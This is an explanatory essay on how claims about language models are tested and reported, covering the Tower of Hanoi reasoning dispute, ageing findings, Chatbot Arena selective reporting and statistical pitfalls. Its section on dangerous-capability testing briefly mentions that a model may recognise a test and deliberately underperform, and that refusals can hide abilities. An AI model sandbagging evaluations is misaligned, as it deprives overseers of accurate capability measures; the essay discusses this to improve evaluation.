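The best-known dispute over a claim that models cannot reason began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They distrusted mathematics benchmarks because of contamination. People had done better on the 2025 AIME contest than on the 2024 one, but models had done worse, as if they had already seen some of the older problems. The researchers used puzzles instead, because they could raise the difficulty one step at a time without changing the rules.

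| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there | Grows roughly in line with n; 11 crossings for three pairs |
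| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in line with n |

The study mainly compared reasoning models with similar models without reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

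On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models while writing less. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On larger ones, accuracy fell to zero for both. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when the prompt contained a method for solving the puzzle, they failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

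A model that fails 25 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 11%, but a rate that high is much less likely if it also fails every trial at several neighbouring sizes. The dispute was over what caused the failures.

### Running out of room

Moving a tower of n disks means moving the top n − 1 out of the way, moving the largest disk, and then moving the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

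*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, estimates that models need about ten tokens to write down a move. The table below uses that figure. Its last two columns give the chance that a solver makes no mistakes if it gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% per move |
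|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost 0 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost 0 | 0.03% |

The answer for 13 disks does not fit within a limit of 64,000 tokens, so failing to write it out is not evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues accepted this point and removed all sizes above 12 disks from the revised version of their paper.

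The output limit cannot explain failures at eight disks, where the answer takes up about 4% of it. Lawsen conceded that most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine disks, and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short. In someone else's rerun of the experiment, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

If the models were merely stopping early, the moves they did list should be correct. Shojaee and colleagues instead found errors early in the lists. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. These errors count strongly against that explanation.

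Ordinary slips are a better explanation for the collapse. As the table shows, a solver that gets each move right 99% of the time would usually solve the puzzle with five disks but almost never with ten, even though it works the same way in both cases. A sudden-looking collapse is therefore poor evidence of a barrier.

A constant rate of slips doesn't quite fit the results either. If the first error in an eight-disk puzzle comes around move 45, the slip rate is about 1 in 45 moves, and a model with that rate would solve only half of five-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Its slips must have become more frequent as the number of disks grew, perhaps because it had more to keep track of.

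Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in the model's choice of words caused the collapse. With the randomness switched off, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks, compared with nine when it was on. That rules out random word choice as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out slips, because a model with no randomness can still make mistakes.

Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate. The models clearly had access to the method, so ignorance of it does not explain their failure to list the moves. The programs are weak evidence of reasoning, however, because a model could have recalled one. Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are a standard exercise.

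### A crossing that nobody can make

The original River Crossing experiment used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for larger groups. It included puzzles with six or more pairs, which Lawsen pointed out have no solution.

The proof considers six pairs and a boat that holds three people. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The first crossing that leaves agents on both banks can carry at most three agents, so at most three pairs end up on the far side. If all the agents there return with the boat, the group has made no progress. Otherwise the boat must bring back one complete pair, which leaves at least four pairs on the near side. From then on, each time one pair crosses, one pair must return. The group could end this cycle only by sending all the remaining agents across together,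 but there are at least four of them and the boat holds three.

With five pairs, only three agents are left at that point, and they fit in the boat. A boat for two people can take at most three pairs across, and a boat for three can take at most five. A boat for four can take any number, because two pairs can cross and one pair can return.

A model that correctly answered "This is impossible" would have scored zero. The testers could have caught the mistake by trying to run the grader on one correct solution for every puzzle size, since no solution exists for six pairs.

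Lawsen found a milder mismatch in Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be very hard to find, while the grader accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instruction would have attempted a harder problem than the one the researchers scored. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

Shojaee and colleagues replied that the impossible cases did not affect their conclusion. They limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and noted that performance had mostly collapsed from three pairs on. The three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings to solve, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first illegal move around the fourth. This is a good reply, because neither impossibility nor lack of room for the answer can explain failure on a solvable 11-move puzzle.

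### Shorter stages and a bigger boat

In September 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran both puzzles ten times per setting with a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*).

To remove the problem of long answers, they split the Tower of Hanoi into stages. At each stage the model was given the current position and wrote the next few moves, and the next stage began from the resulting position. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is further evidence against output length as the cause. The staged version does not test the explanation based on slips, since the model still needs 255 correct moves in total for eight disks, however many answers they are spread across.

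The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. Performance was worse, and problems began at four disks. The moves were usually legal, but the pair often went back and forth without finishing. At least under that condition, this looks more like a failure to plan than a slip.

River Crossing gave the opposite result. With a boat for four, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. It found four and five pairs with a boat for three the hardest, and its success rate was lowest at five. (Dellibarda and colleagues suggest that more than five pairs would be easier again because such puzzles have more solutions. By their own statement of the rule, they have none.)

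The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds because the puzzle requires no search once the solver has found the pattern. Two pairs cross and one pair returns, and this repeats until everyone is on the other side after 197 crossings. The result does show that the model could write nearly 200 correct moves in a row, so length alone is unlikely to explain its failure on a 255-move tower.

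Gemini's results with a boat for two bear more directly on Apple's reply. A boat for two can get at most three pairs across, and the models Apple tested had begun to fail at three pairs. Dellibarda and colleagues list the crossings with a boat for two among the easy ones for Gemini. So the failure at three pairs seems to have been a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general, even in 2025.

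### What is left of Apple's claim

The evidence still supports a narrow version of the result. Several reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably write out correct solutions to the Tower of Hanoi with more than about eight disks, although they had enough room to write them, and some failed a River Crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution. Dellibarda and colleagues also replicated the drop in written reasoning near the point of failure, finding that Gemini used fewer tokens per stage once the tower was too big for it to solve.

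The results for impossible crossings and for answers longer than the limit are invalid, and these failures do not establish a fundamental barrier to reasoning. A model that makes one wrong move in 50 has failed a test of reliability, but it may still have been working through the steps. Shojaee and colleagues also had no human baseline, and many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would make a mistake when writing out 255 moves.

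Giving models the method could have produced the strongest evidence, because carrying out known steps should be much easier than discovering them. But the method for the Tower of Hanoi is so well known that including it in the prompt probably gave the models no new information. Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection by pointing to Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. However, the "algorithm" they supplied for that puzzle is to try every possible move and back up from dead ends. Following it still requires searching for the solution, so it is not surprising that supplying it didn't help.

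Neither Apple nor its critics tested any current model. The closest evidence is GPT-6.2 Astra's almost perfect score on the mathematical and algorithmic questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, but those questions are simple and don't require hundreds of moves without an error. Apple's scores come from older models and should not be quoted as a limit on what models can do now.

### How long a finding lasts

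For *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou of Stanford University took 50 widely cited findings about language models and ran the same tests on 20 newer models. Eight developers had released these between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, the researchers fitted a trend line to the results by release date, read off its value for 30 September 2026, and compared this with the effect in the original paper:

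e = effect on the trend line in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as ever, and 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" if e is 0.2 or less.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

In 2023, for example, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. By this definition, the finding could expire when the rate fell to a fifth of that, with 11% of references still fake, though the newest models rarely invent any. A finding can also expire while the effect remains strong in some models, because the verdict depends on the trend. One expired finding, that models prefer abstracts written by AI, has reversed direction.

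Most of the findings that no longer hold were failures, such as miscounting letters, doing arithmetic badly in unusual number bases, or overlooking facts in the middle of a long text. According to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an effect lasts about 16 months on average. The tendency to reason at length over simple arithmetic disappeared within about six weeks of the finding's publication.

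Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired. With only nine findings, the 95% interval for the share of such findings that expire would run from 27% to 81% even if the sample were random. But it was not random. Developers are most likely to fix widely cited failures, and the test questions for those failures are the most likely to appear in training data. Queen and Zou reused the original setups, so some findings may have expired because newer models had learned the questions, as a small model did with the puzzle about Alice's brothers and sisters. Testing newer models on new questions of the same kind would show which findings had expired because the ability improved.

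None of this means the original papers were wrong. "GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references in this test" was true in 2023 and will always be true. "Language models invent most of their references" is a claim about a whole class of systems, including ones that did not yet exist. If it means every language model, a single reliable model refutes it. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) traces the shift from one kind of claim to the other to the tense of the verb. "The model achieved 68%" reports a result, but "Large language models achieve 68%" describes a population that keeps changing.

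The wording matters because academic research tends to reach readers late. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications, most of them journal articles, that compared language models. The median model was 474 days old when the study testing it appeared online. In 2026, 68.7% of the studies tested models at least a year old, up from 15.8% in 2023. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary, describes an April 2026 paper in PLOS One which reported that doctoral students consistently outperform "GAI", or generative AI, on certain kinds of exam question. The researchers had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and acknowledged this limitation in their discussion.

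A result about older models may still hold for newer ones. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) discusses an Oxford University study of people who used AI for health advice, which the journalist Kevin Roose had criticised for relying on three models, among them GPT-4o. In *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* (2026), Reiter defends the study's value. People using GPT-4o identified a relevant medical condition 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 55% to 67% for a control group without a chatbot. Reiter argues that a newer model might well do better, but that someone has to run the experiment before saying so.

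Queen and Zou's figures support both sides of that argument. Since 44% of the findings had expired, an old failure can't be assumed to hold for today's models. But more than half had not expired, so a finding's age alone isn't enough reason to dismiss it. The safest course is to rerun the test and include the old model if possible, though often it is no longer available. The researchers who audited their own study found in August 2026, about ten weeks after finishing their measurements, that ten of the fifteen models they had named were no longer available.

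### When a low score suits the developer

Developers usually gain from high scores, but tests for dangerous abilities reverse the incentive. A company may have promised to strengthen its safeguards or delay release once its model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A low score then lets the company release the model sooner and at less expense. Like Apple's researchers, the company is using failures to argue that a model cannot do something, so it needs the same controls.

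In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, creator of the website AI Lab Watch, examined evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The models' scores often looked high, but the companies seldom explained why those scores meant that a model was safe. Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies did too little to elicit the models' abilities, so the tests understated what the models could do, and that they published too little for outsiders to judge by how much. These objections concern the companies' arguments and do not show that any of the models was dangerous.

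Suppose a developer gives its model 20 attempts at a hacking task and all of them fail. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would fail all 20 in 36% of such tests. An attacker who can make 100 attempts with the same model, and can tell when one has worked, has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. For this kind of risk, pass@k for a large k is a much better measure than the single-attempt score.

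More attempts do not help if the test condition prevents success. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses every question scores zero even if it could answer them. Someone who gets around the refusals will then have access to an ability that the test never measured. Testers can avoid this by using a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse. They also have to allow for the possibility that a model recognises the test and underperforms on purpose.

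The most convincing evidence that a model cannot do a task is its failure at an easier version. If a model has good tools and a plan written by an expert, and still cannot break into an undefended network, it is unlikely to break into a defended one with less help. If it succeeds, the developer can no longer use the test as evidence of safety, though success does not prove that the model is dangerous.

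Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it had not determined whether the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, but that it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Requiring safeguards until an ability is ruled out puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model lacks it. This works only if a weak test does not count as ruling the ability out. Otherwise a developer can still get the answer it wants by testing badly.

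## Reporting the best of many runs, prompts or model versions

A developer can also get the answer it wants by testing a model properly many times and publishing only the best result. This is selective reporting, or publishing some results and withholding others because of how they came out. If we know how many results there were, we can estimate how far the best one is likely to exceed the model's true score.

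### The best of ten runs

If a model has an even chance of answering each question in a 30-question contest correctly, its score averages 50%, with a standard error of 9.1 points. If a tester runs the model ten times, the average of the ten scores will be close to 50%, but the highest will nearly always be well above 50%.

If F(x) is the chance that one run scores x or less, the chance that all N independent runs do so is F(x)^N. The highest score follows this second distribution, which shifts upward as N grows. For scores that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard error σ, the highest score averages

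μ + c_N σ, where c_N = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x. One run scores x and the other N − 1 score below it. We multiply by N because any of the runs could be the highest.

| Runs (N) | c_N | Average highest score, 30 questions | Average highest score, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
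| 2 | 0.56 | 55% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 61% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 64% | 52.4% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 67% | 53.0% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 73% | 54.0% |

Reporting the best of ten runs instead of a single run adds 14 points on the short contest, and reporting the best of a hundred adds only 9 more. A critic who reported the worst of ten runs of the same model would get 36% on average.

Error bars don't correct for choosing the best run. The usual 95% interval lies entirely above the true rate about 2.5% of the time for a single run, but about 22% of the time for the best of ten runs (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

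The best of ten runs is also different from pass@10, which counts a question as solved if any of the ten attempts at it succeeded. In this example, the model's pass@10 is 99.9%. The same ten runs can therefore yield a score of 50% (the average), 64% (the best run) or 99.9% (pass@10), and each is correct if the report labels it accurately.

The inflation is smaller when questions differ in difficulty, because a model gives the same result nearly every time on very easy and very hard questions. If the model has a 90% chance on 15 of the questions and a 10% chance on the other 15, its average is still 50%, but the standard error between runs falls to 5.5 points and the best of ten runs averages 58%. If it always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, every run scores 50%, so reporting the best run doesn't inflate the score.

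Reporting only the best run can turn a near-perfect score into a perfect one. A model with a 97% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly gets a perfect score in 40% of its runs. A developer who runs it ten times has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one perfect score to report.

### Luck and real differences

Runs of one model with one prompt differ only by luck. Prompts and model versions can also differ in quality, so the best scorer may be both better and luckier than the rest. If the true abilities have a standard deviation of σ_true and each score has a random error of σ_luck, the best of N scores exceeds the average by

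c_N √(σ_true² + σ_luck²)

and the share of this gain that comes from luck is σ_luck² / (σ_true² + σ_luck²).

Suppose a tester tries ten prompts whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each score has a random error of 4 points. On average, the best-scoring prompt will score 7.7 points above the mean of the ten, and 4.9 of those points will be luck that disappears when the tester tries the prompt on new questions. The other 2.8 are a real improvement, and a tester who wants to know what the model can do is right to keep them. Rerunning the same questions is a weaker check, because the prompt may suit those questions by chance.

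### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

In spring 2025, a group of researchers accused Chatbot Arena, then the most influential AI leaderboard, of letting a few companies choose their best results in private. The site opened in 2023 and has since changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then turns the votes into ratings R, such that

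P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model rated 50 points above another should win 57% of their contests, and one rated 100 points above should win 64%. The votes record which answer people prefer, so a high rating is at best indirect evidence of reasoning.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million contests involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models were on the leaderboard. Cohere staff had begun asking questions after one of their models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

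Companies could test unreleased models on the site under code names and see the ratings privately. To identify the makers, Singh and colleagues collected contests from January to March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Another 16 from Meta were on a separate leaderboard for images. These counts are approximate because a model can name the wrong maker. Some of the site's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

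They then simulated a company that tests up to 50 variants and publishes the one with the highest rating. The revised paper gives two incompatible results. Its main text and an appendix put the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants, while a summary box puts it at about 100 points for 10. The first figure is more believable because it requires the variants' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, whereas the second requires 65. In another simulation, a company with weaker models on average overtook a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival submitted only one.

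Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the organisers they were identical. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

### The organisers' reply

Arena correctly answered that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was statistical noise, since their error margins overlapped. Each rating had a standard error of about 11 points, so two ratings would typically differ by about 12. But a company that can pick the higher-rated of two copies would gain about 6 points on average from this noise.

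The organisers also rejected the simulation. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the original version had drawn ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, so their choice determined the result. The revised simulation generates contests and calculates ratings from them, but it still depends on an assumption about how much the variants differ. According to Arena's analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each raises the best rating by only about 11 points, and the effect shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

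The two sides were measuring different things. The organisers simulated identical variants, so their 11 points come entirely from luck. The appendix by Singh and colleagues gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain; the exact constant for 50 variants gives about 14. Their 50-point figure is for variants that differ in true strength, and most of it is not luck. With 27 variants, 3,000 votes each and a true standard deviation of 20 points, the best variant would rate about 42 points above the average, and only about 4 of those points would be luck.

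Arena considers the remaining points a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair defence of using the rating to measure how much visitors like the released model, but it is weaker when the ranking is used to compare companies, because a company with 27 tries will tend to beat an equally good one with a single try. The chosen variant may also be better only at pleasing the site's visitors.

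The organisers denied favouring large companies. They said any developer could submit variants, that they had published their policy in March 2024, and that they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025. But they promised to say explicitly in future that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear.

In a short first reply, they had stressed that they published only the score of the model a company released. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by the reply and thought it did not address a point in the paper. Publishing only the released model's score does not prevent selection if the company decides which model to release after seeing all the scores.

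Private testing also gave companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. They trained three versions of a small model to see whether such data could help. The version trained on the most data from the site won 49.9% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, compared with 23.5% for the version trained on none. The first version's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly.

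Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and that an AI model, not a person, judges the answers. The experiment therefore does not measure how far a rating on the live site would rise, but it shows that a model can improve a great deal on one kind of prompt without improving in general.

The paper also criticised how the site retired models. The site's code listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests. In a simulation with four models where the kind of prompt changed over time, removing one model partway through altered the final ranking. The organisers agreed to publish a list of retired models.

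### The Llama 4 version that Meta did not release

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a company that tested 27 private variants before one model appeared publicly in second place. The Llama 4 model with that rank was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was not the model that people could download.

Willison (2025) quoted the leaderboard's organisers as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The organisers published more than 2,000 of the customized model's contests and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked far lower, at around 32nd.

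The high rating was a real result for the experimental model, but it was misleading because readers took it as evidence about the model they could use. More votes would not have corrected this mistake, since they would only have made the experimental model's rating more precise.

The organisers have since tightened their rules. From May 2025, if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena marked the rating as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release (LMArena, 2025). By April 2026, any rating based on votes from before release was preliminary until enough new votes had arrived (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). A company that wanted a rating before a model's official release also had to confirm in writing that the tested and released models were identical. The April rules still let companies choose a system prompt (standing instructions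 that the model reads before the user's prompt), but the current rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omit the sentence allowing this.

New votes are a good way to correct for luck, because nobody used them to choose the model. But if the old votes still count, some of the luck stays in the rating, and with 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, 60% of it would remain.

Singh and colleagues had asked for the score of every variant tested to be published and for a strict limit on the number of variants, for example three at a time. The current rules contain neither of these stronger measures. Companies can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want.

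### How large a lead has to be

Outsiders seldom know how many variants a company tried, so they cannot subtract the inflation that comes from reporting only the best one. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many hidden variants there could have been before a published lead stopped being convincing.

Reporting only the best of several variants inflates the result less when the variants are alike. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so testing a second version adds less chance of a lucky high score than testing an unrelated model would. Under a range of assumptions about similarity, Yang and Chen found that 27 variants are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones. A lead normally has to exceed about 1.6 standard errors to be significant in a one-sided test. If it came from the best of 27 such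 variants and the rest went unreported, it would have to exceed 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors.

Testers can easily overestimate how similar model versions are by measuring similarity on the wrong score. In one family of models, the correlation between two versions was typically about 0.90 when the researchers pooled all the questions from two benchmarks. But the correlation was only 0.46 for the score of interest, which was the plain average of the two benchmark results. The smaller benchmark, GSM8K, supplied 8.6% of the questions but about 91% of the random variation in the average, and the versions agreed less on it. A tester who used the pooled figure would correct too little for selection.

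Yang and Chen then checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not significant, even assuming nobody had picked the best of several variants. Neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to have close scores, which makes this result less alarming. One of the three significant leads would no longer be significant if the company had tried as few as three variants.

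### Prompts, settings and single runs

A developer can choose the prompt, temperature or harness that gives the best score, just as they can choose the best model version, and they may do so unintentionally. A researcher who sees a disappointing score may look for a fault in the prompt, fix it and run the test again, but accept a pleasing score without checking the prompt.

Repeating a run is sometimes justified. If a server failure cut off half of the answers, the tester should discard that run whatever its score. Repetition becomes a problem when the tester uses the scores to choose which runs count. One check is to ask whether the tester would still have rejected a prompt or run if it had scored ten points higher.

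When a report gives the result of only one run, readers can't tell whether there were others or how much the result would vary. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on about a hundred everyday tasks each day from August 17 to 31, 2026. The top three (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5) often changed places. At least one of the companies could therefore have reported a first place by choosing its day, and a rival could have done the same a few days later.

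Some of this movement may reflect real changes, because companies modify models after release. In a trial in July, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, around the time OpenAI announced a change to it. But on such a short test, chance alone could reorder nearly equal models. Averaging the fifteen days would give a much better ranking than any single day.

### Weak baselines

A claimed improvement is the difference between two scores, so a low baseline increases it as much as a high result does. Suppose researchers try twenty settings for a new method and report the best score, but try only one setting for the old method. If the methods are equally good and the settings make no real difference, the new one will still appear better by 1.87 standard errors on average, or 17 points on the 30-question contest.

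A measurement error can also make the baseline too low. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of math problems, but the grader marks a quarter of its correct answers wrong because they are in the wrong format, so it scores 45%. Researchers then train the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers in the expected format, and its score rises to 60%. The model has learned to format its answers, which is useful, but it has not become better at math.

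*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues rechecked seven papers in 2025 that had reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. Each paper compared a model's scores before and after the training. Chandak and colleagues found that the "before" scores were well below scores that others had already reported for the same models. The improvements disappeared when measured against those higher scores.

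This result refutes the size of the gains reported in those papers, but it does not show that reinforcement learning never improves reasoning. DeepSeek's model gained 62 points on AIME 2024 during such training, and a badly measured baseline is a poor explanation for a gain that large.

Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose repeated runs showed how much scores on small contests vary, also retested published models under the same conditions and reached a similar conclusion. Most of the reinforcement-learning methods they examined brought only modest gains, far below the original claims, and some of the gains on AIME 2024 did not carry over to other tests. Training on worked solutions gave more consistent improvements. The models were small and dated from 2025, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current training methods, but old and new versions still need to be tested in the same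 way.

Weak baselines are common elsewhere in machine learning too. Stoltz and colleagues cite a 2024 review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. Of these papers, 60 understated how well the standard methods perform.

Someone arguing that models cannot reason can make the opposite mistake by choosing too strong a baseline. Comparing a model's average attempt with the best of several human experts favors the humans, because only their results are selected. A fair comparison would use the average expert, or the model's best result from the same number of tries.

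### Failed attempts behind announced discoveries

An announcement that AI has solved an open problem is usually a selected result as well. If a laboratory gives a model 1,000 open problems and announces five solutions, the public may never hear about the other 995. Mossel criticises this omission.

Leaving out the failures can matter a great deal when people have to judge whether a solution is correct, though it does not weaken a computer-checked proof. Suppose the five solutions are right, the model also offers wrong solutions to the other 995 problems, and reviewers catch 99% of the wrong ones. The reviewers will still accept about ten wrong solutions, so the laboratory would announce about 15 discoveries, two-thirds of them false.

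This danger grows with the number of candidates. In 2023, a team that included researchers at Google DeepMind announced that its AI system had found 2.2 million new materials. Stoltz and colleagues cite a later review that found little evidence that any of them were both new and useful. Even a very good filter would let thousands of mistakes into a list that long.

Leaving out failures also makes discoveries look cheaper than they are. If each of the 1,000 attempts costs $200, the five correct solutions cost $40,000 each. A report that gives only the cost of the successful attempts would put the figure at $200. (Continuing to run a model until it succeeds raises a related problem about when to stop.)

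The five real solutions still show that the model can solve some problems, but readers can't judge how reliably it does so without knowing how many it attempted.

### Reported scores that hold up

Selective reporting is possible almost everywhere, but that does not mean most published scores are badly inflated. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own GPQA-Diamond scores with the published ones:

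| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

No difference was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration seems to be rare. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, but eight coin tosses would give at least six heads about 14% of the time. (Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that the company had endorsed.)

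The comparison is much better at ruling out large exaggerations than small ones. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so a published score could be 4 points too high without failing the test. On 198 questions, choosing the best of ten runs would raise a score near 85% by at most about 3.9 points. The eight results are more informative together. Their average difference is 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1 point, so an average inflation of more than about 2.5 points is unlikely.

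Other checks have found larger gaps. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a 2023 test of one of Google's first Gemini models, in which outside researchers measured 65.2% on MMLU, compared with the 71.8% Google reported. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance cannot explain the difference, but different prompts or ways of reading the answers might.

All the models in Epoch's comparison are well behind current ones, and a benchmark with a complicated harness would give a developer many more settings to choose from. Epoch also tested only models that companies had released. If a company had picked the best of twenty versions, a new test would remove the luck from its score, but we would still know nothing about the other nineteen. Llama 4 shows the limits of such a check. Maverick's published GPQA score differed from Epoch's by no more than chance could explain, but the Llama 4 model that ranked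 second on Chatbot Arena was one that nobody could download.

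## Deciding when to stop testing

A tester who publishes every run can still bias the result by choosing when to stop. Testers have to decide when they have collected enough answers, when to give up on a problem the model hasn't solved, and when to stop improving the prompt and tools. If they make these decisions after seeing some of the results, the final result will tend to support what they hoped to find.

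### Checking the scores as they come in

Suppose a tester compares two equally good models on up to 500 questions, using a significance test at the 5% level. This means the tester declares a winner if a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis that the models are equally good. A tester who looks only once, after all 500 questions, will wrongly declare a winner 5% of the time. One who looks after every 100 questions and stops at the first significant gap has five chances to make that mistake, and so will make it more often.

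Statisticians use the term optional stopping for deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results so far. In 1969 Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe worked out how much it raises the false-positive rate of a 5% test when the looks are equally spaced:

| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
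| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five independent tests would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The rate here is lower because, as the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* explains, each look includes all the data from the earlier ones. But the rate keeps rising with each additional look, because the gap between the models, measured in standard errors, drifts up and down as answers come in. With unlimited questions, it will eventually cross any fixed threshold.

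A critic who wants to report "no significant improvement" can make that result more likely by stopping early. Suppose a new model's true success rate is 80% and the old one's is 75%. If each answers 100 questions, the measured gap has a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, and a significance test has only a 13% chance of detecting the improvement. With 2,000 questions each, the chance rises to 97%.

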